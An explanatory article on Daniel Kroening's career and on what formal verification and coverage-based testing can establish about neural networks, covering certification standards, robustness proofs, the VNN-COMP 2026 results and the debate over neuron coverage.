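# Daniel Kroening on what formal methods can and cannot guarantee about learned systems

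## Kroening's work and the certification practice he starts from

Daniel Kroening is a computer scientist who works on formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system has a stated property or finding a counterexample. For most of his career he worked on conventional systems, such as computer chips and programs in languages like C. From about 2018 he and a group of co-authors, most of them at British universities and a government defence laboratory, turned to neural networks, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from a programmer's instructions. They asked how much of the practice regulators use to accept aircraft and car software would apply to these networks.

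### Career

Kroening took his doctorate at Saarland University in 2001, according to the University of Oxford's page *Daniel Kroening*. His best-known tool is CBMC, the C Bounded Model Checker, which he published with Edmund Clarke and Flavio Lerda in 2004. A user gives CBMC a C program and a property, such as that the program never reads past the end of an array. CBMC unrolls each loop a fixed number of times, combines the result with the claim that the property fails in one logical formula, and passes it to a solver. Any values the solver finds that make the formula true are an input that triggers the bug. If no such values exist, the property holds for every input, up to the chosen number of loop rounds. Ordinary testing cannot give a result that strong, but a check that unrolls ten rounds can miss a bug that first appears in the eleventh, unless the tool also shows that the loop never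 gets that far. Amazon Web Services has used CBMC on its C code, including the code that boots machines in its data centres.

Kroening was a professor at Oxford from 2008 to 2020, and his Magdalen College profile, *Professor Daniel Kroening*, gives his research interest as automated reasoning about trained software components, particularly deep neural networks. In 2016 he and Peter Schrammel founded Diffblue, an Oxford spin-out whose main product writes unit tests for Java code. He then went to Amazon. His profile *Daniel Kroening* from FSE 2026, a software engineering conference held in Montreal in July, lists him as a Senior Principal Applied Scientist at Amazon, working on the correctness of the Neuron Compiler, which turns machine-learning models into instructions for Amazon's own AI chips. A compiler is correct if the compiled program computes the same function as the original model,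 whether or not the model learned a good function, so his present job is closer to CBMC than to the papers on neural networks.

### The public record

Almost everything Kroening has published on learned systems has co-authors, and none of the three texts discussed here separates one author's opinion from another's. Huang, Kroening and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks*, reviewed 202 papers and set out the general position, which they revised up to 2020. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Testing Deep Neural Networks*, with Kroening as third author, proposed ways to measure how thoroughly a set of tests exercises a network. Both papers have co-authors from the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), part of the UK Ministry of Defence. The testing paper carries a notice that the ministry sponsored part of the research and that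 the contents do not represent its views. The same research also produced DeepConcolic, a public tool that *Tutorials on Testing Neural Networks* (2021) presents as a collection of methods for image networks, recurrent networks and random forests.

When Kroening speaks alone, he mostly speaks as a company founder. In Bdaily's *Oxford Uni spin-out has raised largest European Series A round yet*, a 2017 announcement of a $22 million investment in Diffblue, he called it "unrealistic to believe that humans can guarantee [software's] safety and security". Quoting this as a judgment on neural networks would be a mistake, because he was talking about software in general and the remark leads up to a description of Diffblue's products.

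An opinion piece from the same year does discuss AI that misbehaves. Information Age's *Why AI is set to fix human error*, credited as "sourced by" Kroening, says that only human error could make AI misbehave and that the real danger is AI that "isn't smart enough". Its example is a Tesla crash in which the Autopilot sensors failed to distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky, which it attributes to human error in the code. It proposes AI that tests software as the remedy, with Diffblue as the example. This view fits poorly with the papers Kroening later co-authored, which hold that a learned system can run exactly the code its programmers intended and still mislabel what it sees, so better code would not help.

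His other solo appearances bear even less on the question, so his technical position has to come from the papers. In *Machine Learning Lends a Hand for Automated Software Testing* he called testing and debugging the most hated part of a developer's job, and in *AI skills are essential for businesses* (Kroening, 2019) he urged companies to train their existing staff in AI rather than wait for graduates.

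### How safety-critical software earns approval

That position starts from certification, the process in which a manufacturer shows an authority, before deployment, that a product meets its requirements. Huang and colleagues give the European Aviation Safety Agency and the Vehicle Certification Agency as examples of such authorities. The manufacturer refines high-level requirements into a specification, a precise statement of what the system must do, and engineers can then check the system against it. The main standards are DO-178C for airborne software (the successor to DO-178B) and ISO 26262 for road vehicles. According to teaching slides from the University of Liverpool, where Xiaowei Huang works, the reasoning behind both is that software should count as assured if the manufacturer can produce evidence from the whole life cycle that it carried out the right processes properly.

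An assurance case is a structured argument, based on this evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Its main claim might be that a flap controller is safe for a particular aircraft. Narrower claims about hazards and how the software handles each one support that claim, and are supported in turn by test reports, reviews and sometimes proofs. An assessor can challenge any step in the argument. The argument can be good without proving that the software is correct.

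Tests make up much of the evidence, so an assessor needs a way to judge whether there are enough of them. A coverage criterion measures how much of a system's structure a set of tests has exercised. The simplest is statement coverage, which reaches 100% once the tests have run every statement in the program. A more demanding one is modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which NASA developed. A "decision" is a point where the program can take different paths, and its "conditions" are the separate true-or-false facts that determine which path it takes. MC/DC requires tests to show that each condition can change the decision's outcome by itself.

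Sun and colleagues illustrate MC/DC with the decision ((a > 3) or (b = 0)) and (c ≠ 4). Four tests are enough:

| Test | a > 3 | b = 0 | c ≠ 4 | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | false | true | false | false |
| 2 | true | false | true | true |
| 3 | false | false | true | false |
| 4 | false | true | true | true |

Tests 2 and 3 differ only in whether a > 3, and the outcome changes, so this condition affects the outcome on its own. Tests 3 and 4 show the same for b = 0, and tests 1 and 4 show it for c ≠ 4.

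The first two tests alone make each condition, and the decision as a whole, come out true once and false once, which is all that weaker criteria require. But suppose a programmer had accidentally left out b = 0, so that the program checked only (a > 3) and (c ≠ 4). Tests 1 and 2 would still give the right answers. Test 4 would expose the mistake, because the correct program returns true and the faulty one returns false. MC/DC also needs far fewer tests than trying every combination. Three conditions have eight combinations and ten have 1,024, but eleven well-chosen tests can be enough for ten conditions.

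*Tutorials on Testing Neural Networks* describes MC/DC as mandatory under both the aviation and the automotive standards. Sun and colleagues say that the aviation guidance requires it only for the most critical software. They concede that the extent to which coverage ensures correct behaviour is debatable, and claim only that high coverage raises confidence. Coverage measures how much of the program the tests reached. A separate rule, the test oracle, determines whether each test passed, and for ordinary software that rule comes from the specification.

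### Certification plus explanation

Huang and colleagues summarise their proposal for neural networks as "Trustworthiness = Certification + Explanation". They take both terms from the automotive and avionics industries, where certification happens before a product goes into use and explanation happens whenever someone needs it during the product's lifetime. A user manual explains common behaviour, and when something unexpected happens, investigators work out why and write a formal report. On this view, a user can trust a system if an authority has certified it and someone can give a good explanation of anything it does.

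In this formula, research on verification and testing serves certification, and research on interpreting networks serves explanation. Attacks on networks, and defences against them, fit less well. The authors review them for insight but do not accept them as certification techniques, because they yield no clear assurance evidence. An attack may fail to find an input that fools the network even though one exists.

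The authors stipulate this account of trust because established industries work that way. They do not try to show that people trust systems of this kind, or would be right to. Its first half also depends on requirements that someone can write down precisely, which makers of flap controllers have and makers of image classifiers mostly lack. Nobody has a specification of what a pedestrian looks like, so the authors rely on human judgement and count a network as wrong when its label differs from the one a person would give.

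### Networks, activation patterns and adversarial examples

The networks in these papers consist of layers of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the values from the previous layer by weights set by training, adds the results and a constant, and passes the total through an activation function. This function is usually ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The last layer holds one score for each label, and the network's answer is the label with the highest score.

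Sun and colleagues use an example network small enough to work through by hand. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and three neurons in its first hidden layer, which compute 4x₁ + x₂, −2x₂ and −x₁ + x₂. For the input (0, 1) the totals are 1, −2 and 1. ReLU turns the −2 into zero, so the first and third neurons are on and the second is off. This record of which ReLU neurons are on and off for a given input is called the activation pattern. The input (0.1, 0.5) gives the same pattern in this layer, and for every input that does, the total at the first neuron of the next layer is 7x₁ + 3x₂. At (0, −1) the pattern changes to off, on, off, and the same total becomes 14x₂. A ReLU network therefore computes a linear formula for each activation pattern. Each formula is easy to analyse, but the number of patterns makes the whole network difficult, since *n* neurons allow up to 2ⁿ of them.

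Such networks are known to be vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are inputs that a network labels differently from very similar, correctly classified ones, although a person would see no reason to. Huang and colleagues show a picture of a green traffic light that a state-of-the-art network classifies as red after a single pixel is changed, and a medical record whose classification flips from positive to negative because of two misspelt words. They point out that the name is partly a historical accident, since no adversary need be involved. Rain on the road can be enough to make a driving network steer left when it should steer right.

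Local robustness expresses the absence of such cases as a property that a verifier can check. A network is locally robust around an input if it gives the same label to every input within a set distance. In symbols, let x₀ be the original input, *d* the distance, and f_j(x) the network's score for label *j*. The network is locally robust on the region of all inputs x with ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ *d* if there is one label *l* such that f_l(x) ≥ f_j(x) for every x in the region and every other label *j*. A person has to choose both *d* and how to measure distance. One common measure takes the largest change to any single pixel, and another counts how many pixels changed. The altered traffic light is very close to the original by the second measure but may be far away by the first.

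If *d* is small enough that no person would change their mind about the picture, then an adversarial example within distance *d* of x₀ is exactly a counterexample to local robustness at x₀. Local robustness therefore gives formal verification a definite property to prove or refute without a specification of what a traffic light is. The requirement is modest because it covers only the pictures close to one given picture.

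### Why code coverage fails on a network

A manufacturer would learn little about a network by applying MC/DC to the program that runs it, because that program is short and nearly the same for every network. It consists of a few loops that multiply, add and apply ReLU. Almost any single image makes every statement run. The only interesting decision in the code is whether a neuron's total is negative. That decision has one condition, so the same image also satisfies MC/DC if it turns one neuron on and leaves another off. A network with random weights, which classifies no better than chance, would reach the same full coverage with the same image.

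Sun and colleagues, drawing on earlier work by Rob Ashmore of Dstl and Elizabeth Lennon, say the general reason is that a network's control flow is not enough to represent the knowledge it acquires in training. That knowledge is in the weights, which code coverage does not measure.

A network's activation patterns are its closest equivalent to the branching of an ordinary program. According to another set of slides from the University of Liverpool, one activation pattern corresponds to one execution path through a program, and going through all the patterns would amount to formal verification, but a network can have more than 2^10,000 of them. A verifier therefore has to rule out whole groups of patterns at once, and a tester has to choose which few to try.

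## What exact verification can prove about a neural network, and where it stops

### Four kinds of guarantee

Huang and colleagues distinguish four kinds of guarantee that a verifier can give. With a Boolean guarantee, the verifier either confirms that the property holds or returns a counterexample. An approximate guarantee bounds the answer from one side. For example, a verifier might prove that no change smaller than 0.01 alters a picture's label, when the true limit is 0.03. That result doesn't establish whether a change of 0.02 could alter the label. An anytime approximate guarantee gives bounds on both sides, say 0.01 and 0.08, which move closer together the longer the program runs. A user can stop the program at any moment and still have correct bounds.

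All three need a mathematical proof. A statistical guarantee needs no proof, but states how likely the claim is to be wrong. It is easier to obtain but also easier to overrate. For example, the CLEVER method samples how steeply the network's scores vary near an input to estimate how far the input can move before its label changes. Huang and colleagues cite machine-learning researcher Ian Goodfellow's objection that this is only a statistical approximation of the safe distance, so an adversarial example may lie closer than the estimate.

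### Counting the patterns in a small network

To prove local robustness exactly, a verifier searches the region around an input for a point where another label gets the highest score. Within one activation pattern, every score is linear, and so are the conditions that define the pattern. A standard solver can therefore quickly decide whether the pattern contains a point in the region where the label changes. If no pattern contains such a point, the network is locally robust there.

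The six hidden neurons in the earlier example network allow 2⁶ = 64 patterns. The first hidden layer outputs a = ReLU(4x₁ + x₂), b = ReLU(−2x₂) and c = ReLU(−x₁ + x₂). With the weights that Huang and colleagues give, the second hidden layer computes 2a − 7b + c, 3a + 6b − 5c and −a + 4b + 9c.

Suppose both inputs lie between 0 and 1, excluding x₂ = 0, where the second neuron's total is exactly zero. The first neuron is then always on and the second always off, so b = 0. The third neuron is on when x₁ is at most x₂.

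If x₁ is greater than x₂, then c is also zero and the second layer's totals are 2a, 3a and −a. That gives a single pattern. If x₁ is at most x₂, the totals are 7x₁ + 3x₂, 17x₁ − 2x₂ and 8x₂ − 13x₁. The first of these is always positive, while the others change sign where x₁/x₂ equals 2/17 and 8/13. Only four patterns ever occur:

| x₁/x₂ | First hidden layer | Second hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| below 2/17 | on, off, on | on, off, on |
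| 2/17 to 8/13 | on, off, on | on, on, on |
| 8/13 to 1 | on, off, on | on, on, off |
| above 1 | on, off, off | on, on, off |

A verifier can get close to this answer without trying all 64 patterns. It first works out the range of each neuron's total from the ranges of the inputs. This fixes three of the six neurons and leaves three undecided, with totals between −1 and 1, −5 and 15, and −5 and 9, so eight patterns remain. It then splits on the undecided neuron in the first layer. If that neuron is off, the other two are determined and one pattern is left. If it is on, four patterns are left, and the solver rules out one of them because x₁/x₂ would have to be both below 2/17 and above 8/13.

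Smaller regions are even easier to verify. If each coordinate can move by 0.05 around the input (0.2, 0.8), the ranges alone fix the state of all six neurons, so the network is linear throughout the region and the verifier needs to check only one pattern. Around (0.5, 0.8), a region of the same size crosses the 8/13 boundary, and two patterns occur. The work therefore depends much more on how many neurons the verifier cannot fix in advance than on how many the network has. In the worst case, 50 undecided neurons still allow more than 10¹⁵ patterns.

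### Encodings and worst-case cost

In practice, verifiers pass the whole question to a constraint solver. One common encoding, mixed integer linear programming, gives each neuron an extra variable *t* that must be 0 or 1. If the neuron's total is *s* and its output is *z*, the constraints are z ≥ s, z ≤ s + Mt, z ≥ 0 and z ≤ M(1 − t), where M is a number larger than any total can be. Setting t = 0 forces z = s, so the neuron is on, and setting t = 1 forces z = 0, so it is off. When the solver proves that one value of *t* is impossible, it discards half the remaining combinations.

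Reluplex, which Guy Katz and colleagues published in 2017, extends the simplex algorithm, a classic method for solving linear constraints. It first solves the linear part of the problem, then applies extra rules to make each neuron's output match ReLU.

Exact verification is hard under any encoding. Huang and colleagues report that it is NP-complete, whether one measures the size of the problem by hidden neurons, as Katz and colleagues did, or by input dimensions, as Wenjie Ruan and colleagues did. A proposed counterexample is easy to check by running the network on it. But no known method always finds a counterexample, or shows that none exists, without taking exponential time on some networks.

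*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of test problems by Edoardo Manino that illustrates the reason. The problems encode logical formulas as ReLU networks with one hidden layer. Each network can produce a certain output exactly when some choice of true and false values satisfies its formula. A verifier that was fast on every network could therefore quickly decide whether any such formula can be satisfied, which is the original NP-complete problem.

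The practical results that Huang and colleagues surveyed were consistent with the theory. The earliest solver-based method they reviewed had handled fewer than ten neurons. They put the limit for exact methods and simple bounds at a few thousand hidden neurons, with some approximate methods reaching 10,000, while state-of-the-art networks at the time had millions. They concluded that verification had a scalability problem and turned to testing as a less computationally demanding complement.

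### The case for pursuing proof anyway

NP-completeness concerns the hardest cases, and the questions people want answered may not be among them. If a proof is feasible, it can cover every input in a region around a picture, while even a tiny region contains far more inputs than anyone could test.

Much of the work on large networks in the survey comes from Marta Kwiatkowska, a computer scientist at Oxford, and her collaborators, who include Huang. Their approach relies on a limit, K, on how much any of the network's scores can change per unit of distance. If the winning label leads by *m* at some point, that lead can shrink by at most 2K per unit of distance, because the winning score can fall while another rises. The label therefore cannot change within a distance of m/(2K). A verifier can prove a whole region safe by checking finitely many points whose safe distances cover it. The tool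 DeepGame uses this idea to compute anytime upper and lower bounds on the distance to the nearest adversarial example, meaning the bounds are valid whenever the computation stops. An earlier tool, DLV, searched a finite set of changes exhaustively and ran on VGG16, a large image classifier.

The number of neurons then matters much less, but the number of inputs matters more. With ten points per dimension, varying two pixels requires 100 points, and varying ten requires 10 billion. Huang and colleagues therefore describe DeepGO, another tool from this line of work, as able to handle state-of-the-art networks but limited in how many input dimensions can vary. The disagreement is over what to do first, and Kroening has worked on both sides of it. He and Kwiatkowska co-authored DeepTRE, a 2019 method with converging bounds of this kind.

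Bound-propagation verifiers save computation by reducing the number of undecided neurons. They extend the range calculation from the worked example by using straight lines instead of fixed ranges. The undecided neuron in the first layer has a total *s* between −1 and 1, so its output is at most (s + 1)/2 and at least αs, for any α between 0 and 1. Replacing each undecided neuron with two such lines gives linear bounds on every score, though these bounds are somewhat loose.

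The leading tool, α,β-CROWN, adjusts the values of α to make the bounds as tight as it can. If the bounds are still too loose to give an answer, it splits an undecided neuron into an "on" case and an "off" case and bounds each separately, processing many cases at once on a graphics processor. When the bounds prove a case safe, the tool does not need to check the patterns inside it one by one. Repeating this over smaller and smaller cases can produce an exact answer, even though each bound is approximate.

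### What verifiers could handle in 2026

The annual VNN-COMP competition runs verifiers on common problems with equal-cost hardware. In July 2026 α,β-CROWN won, as it had in 2025, and solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94%. Solving a problem means either proving the property or finding a counterexample within the time limit. The headline figure is somewhat flattering, because 1,080 of the problems concern tiny sentence classifiers with about 4,000 parameters (trained weights and constants). Without those the rate is 91%. Results for individual sets of problems are more informative:

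| Networks | Parameters | Property | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, collision-avoidance advice for aircraft | 13,000 | ten rules over ranges of flight situations | 186 of 186 |
| Collins Aerospace, remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000–262,000 | robustness, monotonicity and permitted output ranges | 62 of 62 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | local robustness | 123 of 200 |
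| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | local robustness | 160 of 200 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | local robustness | 18 of 18 |

Tools have become much faster at verifying the ACAS Xu networks, which have 300 neurons each. The original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools solved every problem within a limit of 116 seconds, and α,β-CROWN took about two seconds on many of them. Seven tools solved all the Collins problems, which matter for certification because an aerospace company proposed them as a realistic case for future avionics.

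VGG16 has roughly 13.5 million ReLU neurons, so the old limit of a few thousand no longer holds. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues explain in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) that the VGG16 problems range from changes to a single pixel up to changes across all 150,528 input values. When few pixels vary, or all vary very slightly, most neurons keep the same state throughout the region. But eighteen proofs of this kind do not cover other pictures or larger changes.

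The transformers are about 2,000 times smaller than VGG16 but were much harder to verify. They multiply computed values together and use functions that straight lines approximate less well than ReLU. To make verification easier, the proposers had made them shallow and narrow and replaced one standard component. They had also removed the problems that a simple method could solve, as they did for CIFAR-100, so the solve rates understate how well the tools would do on randomly chosen pictures.

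One tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, far more than any other tool. Kaulen and colleagues point out that the transformer set contains few problems with known adversarial examples, so it may not expose a verifier that wrongly reports "robust". ACT also gave ten incorrect results elsewhere in the main track, so its 200 proofs need independent confirmation.

How a network was trained affects how hard it is to verify as much as its size does. Konstantin Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on six image classifiers trained to be provably robust, with 10,000 pictures for each and a limit of 1,000 seconds per picture. About 5% of the 60,000 checks ran out of time, and for one network 14% did. Such training also lowers accuracy. One of the classifiers labelled 84% of its test pictures correctly, but the verifier could prove only 66% both correct and robust when each colour value could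 change by 2 steps out of 255. For a similar network trained for changes of 8 steps, the figures were 58% and 35%.

None of the benchmarks that Ladner and colleagues describe is a large language model. The sentence classifiers take their input from a language model, but the verifier checks only the small network that comes after it. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) does report checks on a language model itself, GPT-2, which dates from 2019 and has 124 million parameters. These were checks of next-word predictions under small changes to the model's internal numbers. At a change of 0.002, the method certified 40% of samples.

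That figure depends on a safety margin chosen by experiment. A smaller margin certified 54%, but sampling showed that some of those certificates were wrong. With a larger margin, sampling found no errors in 150 GPT-2 checks, which is good evidence but weaker than a proof. GPT-2 is also far smaller than the models people now use, so these results are still far from an exact proof about a current language model.

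### Real numbers and computer arithmetic

Most verification algorithms model a network using real numbers, while a deployed network runs on numbers with limited precision. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, but subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1. Two machines that add a neuron's inputs in different orders can therefore compute slightly different scores. Even a correct proof about the real-number model does not rule out the machines giving different labels to a picture near the boundary between two labels.

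Rounding inside the verifier can also make its proof wrong. Huang and colleagues cite several false results from Reluplex that may have come from its floating-point code. Some tools guard against this. PyRAT, for example, accounts for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor.

The competition organisers tightened their rules in 2026. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that broke the input limits by a small tolerance, so two tools could give opposite answers to one problem and both count as right. A counterexample must now meet the input limits exactly. A tool still earns points if the network's output meets its condition only to within 0.0001, but the result does not count against another tool that reports a proof. Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise because the reference program that checks the outputs also rounds its numbers.

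Ordinary bugs matter too. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. NeuralSAT, in fourth place, made 94 such errors. α,β-CROWN made one, on a set of problems that its own team had proposed and that had deliberately hidden counterexamples. The runner-up, Vibecheck, made none, although its developers built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. Running the network is an easy way to confirm a counterexample, but a claim that none exists is harder to confirm. The competition does not yet require tools to output a proof that a separate program could check, though the organisers name this as a long-term goal.

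### Letting a network propose the proof

If the search for a proof is separate from the check, verification can also use machine learning without trusting what it has learned. *Neural Model Checking* (Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to computer hardware. The system being verified is a circuit design with a precise specification, and the neural network serves only as a proof certificate, evidence that a solver can use to confirm that the property holds.

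To see what the certificate does, suppose a counter in a circuit rises by one on every clock cycle, returns to 0 after 7, and must always reach 7 again. A run would violate this requirement if, from some point on, it never reached 7. While the circuit waits for a 7, the difference between 7 and the current count falls on each cycle and cannot go below zero, so the wait must end. A quantity like this is called a ranking function. Ranking functions can be very hard to find for real designs, so the method trains a network to find one.

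The procedure first translates the negation of the specification into an automaton, a machine that follows the circuit's behaviour. A run of the circuit violates the specification exactly when the automaton can pass through certain marked states infinitely often. The procedure then simulates random runs and trains a network to assign a number to each combined state of circuit and automaton. The number must fall by a set margin on every step from a marked state and never rise on any other step. The training error has to reach exactly zero, because any remaining error means the network breaks these rules on at least one sampled step.

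Zero error on the samples doesn't prove that the network follows both rules on every other step, so a solver searches all possible steps for one that breaks either rule. If it finds one, training resumes with that step as a counterexample. If none exists, the number can fall only finitely many times, so the marked states cannot recur forever and the design meets its specification over unlimited time. The solver checks only one step at a time, which is much easier than exploring every run of the circuit. Before the check, the program converts the network to limited-precision integers so that the solver works with the same kind of arithmetic as the circuit.

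Giacobbe and colleagues tested a prototype of the method against mature software on 194 standard hardware problems. With time limits below five hours, it completed on average 60% more tasks than ABC and 34% more than nuXmv, two leading academic tools, and 11% more than the best commercial tool. It was faster than the commercial tool on 75% of the tasks and at least ten times faster on 29%.

A bad certificate fails the check, so the guarantee does not depend on the quality of the training data or on whether the network generalises. It still relies on the solver, the specification, and the translation of the circuit and specification into logic. If training never produces a valid certificate, the user still does not know whether the design is correct.

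## Testing as a substitute for proof

Testing a network means running it on chosen inputs and checking the answers, so it works on networks far too large for exact proof. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that passing a set of tests guarantees nothing about untried inputs. It does give a manufacturer evidence for an assurance case, and coverage is supposed to determine how strong that evidence is. They reason that a network is less likely to contain undetected bugs if the tests have exercised more of its behaviour. The main dispute is over whether that inference holds for neural networks.

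### Too easy and too hard

In *DeepXplore* (2017), Kexin Pei and colleagues proposed neuron coverage, the first coverage criterion for neural networks. It is the share of neurons that at least one test turns on. They considered it a much better measure of test thoroughness than code coverage, partly because it varies with the network and the inputs.

Sun and colleagues object that a few pictures from the training data can reach 100% neuron coverage. In their small example network, the input (0, 1) turns on the first and third neurons in both hidden layers. The input (0, −1) turns on the second neuron in the first hidden layer and the second and third in the second. These two tests are enough to turn on all six hidden neurons, but they cover only two activation patterns.

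This calculation counts a neuron as on whenever its output is positive. Pei and colleagues let the user set a higher threshold, which makes full coverage much harder. In their experiments, all 10,000 test pictures from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, covered only 57.7% to 83.6% of the neurons in three networks.

At the other extreme, a criterion could require a test for every activation pattern, which Sun and colleagues reject as computationally intractable. They wanted a criterion between the two that a few images would not satisfy but a computer could still work towards.

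### Neurons as decisions and conditions

MC/DC requires tests to show that each condition can change a decision by itself. To apply this to neural networks, Sun and colleagues treat a neuron as a decision and the neurons in the layer before it as its conditions. Tests then cover pairs of neurons in adjacent layers, and each pair requires two inputs.

Under sign-sign coverage, the condition neuron and the decision neuron must both switch between on and off from one input to the other, while every other neuron in the condition neuron's layer stays as it was. Coverage is the percentage of neuron pairs for which the test set contains two such inputs.

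Sun and colleagues illustrate this with the inputs (0.1, 0) and (0, −1), which give these totals before ReLU:

| Input | First layer, neuron 1 | First layer, neuron 2 | First layer, neuron 3 | Second layer, neuron 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0) | 0.4 | 0 | −0.1 | 0.8 |
| (0, −1) | −1 | 2 | −1 | −14 |

Neuron 1 in the first hidden layer switches off. Neuron 2 stays on, because a total of exactly zero counts as on, and neuron 3 stays off. Neuron 1 in the second layer switches off, so the two inputs cover the pair.

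The example also reveals that a covered pair doesn't always show the condition neuron changing the decision neuron by itself. The total in the last column is 2a − 7b + c, where a, b and c are the outputs of the three first-layer neurons. If neuron 1 had switched off and nothing else had changed, the total would have fallen from 0.8 to 0, which still counts as on. It became negative because neuron 2's output rose from 0 to 2. A neuron that stays on can affect the decision differently when its output changes, unlike a condition that stays true in an ordinary program.

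The other three criteria include changes in value as well as switches. The developer decides how large a change has to be to count. In each name, the first word describes the condition neuron and the second describes the decision neuron:

| Criterion | Condition neuron's layer | Decision neuron | Example in the small network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-sign | only the condition neuron switches | switches | (0.1, 0) and (0, −1): 0.8 becomes −14 |
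| Value-sign | no neuron switches, but the condition neuron's value changes | switches | (0, 1) and (0.1, 0.1): 8 becomes −0.5 |
| Sign-value | only the condition neuron switches | does not switch, but its value changes greatly | (0, −1) and (0.1, −0.1): 12 becomes 2.1 |
| Value-value | no neuron switches, but the condition neuron's value changes | does not switch, but its value changes greatly | (0, 1) and (0.1, 0.5): 8 becomes 2.7 |

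Sign-sign coverage is stricter than neuron coverage. Both neurons in a covered pair switch on or off between the two test inputs, so each neuron is on for one input. A test set that covers every pair therefore turns on every neuron.

### Building the test pairs

Random search would rarely find a pair of inputs between which exactly one neuron in a layer switches, so a tool has to construct the pair. For small and medium-sized networks, Sun and colleagues use concolic testing, which runs a program on a concrete input and then solves constraints to find a new input.

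The tool runs the network on a picture and records the activation pattern. It then sets a target pattern by flipping the chosen neurons and leaving the others unchanged. Every total is linear within one pattern, so the tool can search for a picture that produces the target by solving a linear program. The solver returns the matching picture closest to the original, measured by the largest change to any pixel. The linear programs that Sun and colleagues timed had roughly 860 to 1,160 variables, and each took less than a second on a laptop.

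DeepConcolic automates this process. It ranks the targets that no test has covered, picks the most promising target and starting input, and solves for a new input. *Tutorials on Testing Neural Networks* notes that the method accepts only feed-forward classifiers, in which signals pass straight from input to label. It cannot test a network that outputs a steering angle, for example, although the approach could often be extended to such networks.

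For networks with millions of neurons, linear programming is too slow, so Sun and colleagues use a gradient search instead. It starts with a picture and a copy altered by a standard attack, which shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that increases the network's error. If the wrong neurons have switched, the search moves the copy back towards the original. Otherwise it moves the copy further away until the chosen pair meets the criterion. The search stops after a set number of steps, and failing to find a suitable input does not prove that none exists.

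### Results on MNIST and VGG16

Sun and colleagues trained ten networks on MNIST, each with three to five hidden layers and at least 97% accuracy. They generated tests for each criterion and counted a pair of images as adversarial if the images were close together but the network gave them different labels.

| Criterion | Coverage across the ten networks | Adversarial share of test pairs |
|---|---|---|
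| Sign-sign | 86.7–100% | 5.8–18.9% |
| Value-sign | 99.1–100% | 5.0–15.8% |
| Sign-value | 98.3–100% | 2.4–6.7% |
| Value-value | 93.9–100% | 4.5–21.1% |

Pairs in deeper layers tended to be harder to cover, and most of the adversarial examples came from tests of the middle layers. Sun and colleagues also tried a version of sign-sign coverage that takes less computation because it considers only the ten conditions with the largest weights for each decision. It gave similar results.

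For VGG16, a large image classifier, they used the gradient search on 2,000 sampled pairs of neuron sets. They limited the condition set in each pair to 0.1%, 0.5% or 1% of its layer, and the share of adversarial tests was 10.5%, 13.6% and 14.6% respectively. Smaller sets led to subtler adversarial examples. Exact verifiers at the time could not handle networks anywhere near this size, so systematic results on one were an advance.

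These numbers show that the method finds faults, but not that a network has few faults left once its tests reach high coverage, which is what an assurance case needs. Ordinary attacks also find adversarial examples, so the case for coverage depends on whether it provides confidence that attacks cannot provide. Checking this requires comparing test sets of equal size on the same network to see whether those with higher coverage expose more faults.

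### Experiments on neuron coverage

Sun, Huang and colleagues published the criteria in a journal as *Structural Test Coverage Criteria for Deep Neural Networks* (2019). Li, Ma and colleagues argued in *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) that successes credited to coverage were due to the search. In their preliminary experiments, adversarial examples were spread throughout the space that the criteria divide up, while natural pictures were very sparse. A search designed to find adversarial examples would then succeed almost anywhere in that space. This objection applies to the MNIST and VGG16 results, since the linear programs look for the closest possible picture and the gradient search starts from an attack.

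Later work on neuron coverage and its close variants supports the objection. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) describes a study in which Yan and colleagues found DeepHunter, a coverage-driven tool, less effective than a plain gradient attack. Retraining networks on DeepHunter's tests raised their coverage without a matching improvement in quality. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) found that improving coverage did not help robustness. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) reports misbehaviour on unusual inputs even beyond 100% neuron coverage.

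Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, modified two standard attacks to promote higher neuron coverage as well. They generated 2,095 test sets of 100 pictures for eight networks, which classified digits or objects or chose steering angles. For each network and attack, they calculated the correlation between coverage and the share of pictures the network got wrong, at four coverage thresholds. Only two of the 64 correlations were strong and positive, and 33 were negative. Both strong ones came from one digit network under one attack, and under the other attack that network's correlations at the same thresholds were −0.16 and −0.10.

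The coverage figure depended heavily on the threshold. Before any attack, the pictures covered 86% of neurons on average at a threshold of 0, but 1.2% at a threshold of 0.75. Increasing coverage also skewed the tests. In one experiment with equal numbers of each digit, the altered pictures had about 40% higher coverage, but the network labelled 45% of them as 8. Pictures of 8s tend to turn on more neurons, so altering other digits until the network labelled them as 8 was an easy way to raise coverage.

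Some of the bad result comes from the experiment's design. A search with two goals has to compromise between them, and the average attack success rate fell from 65% to 35% as the weight on coverage increased. The experiment is therefore better evidence against using neuron coverage as a target for generating tests than against using it to judge existing tests. Harel-Canada and colleagues also warn mainly against using it as a target and do not call it useless.

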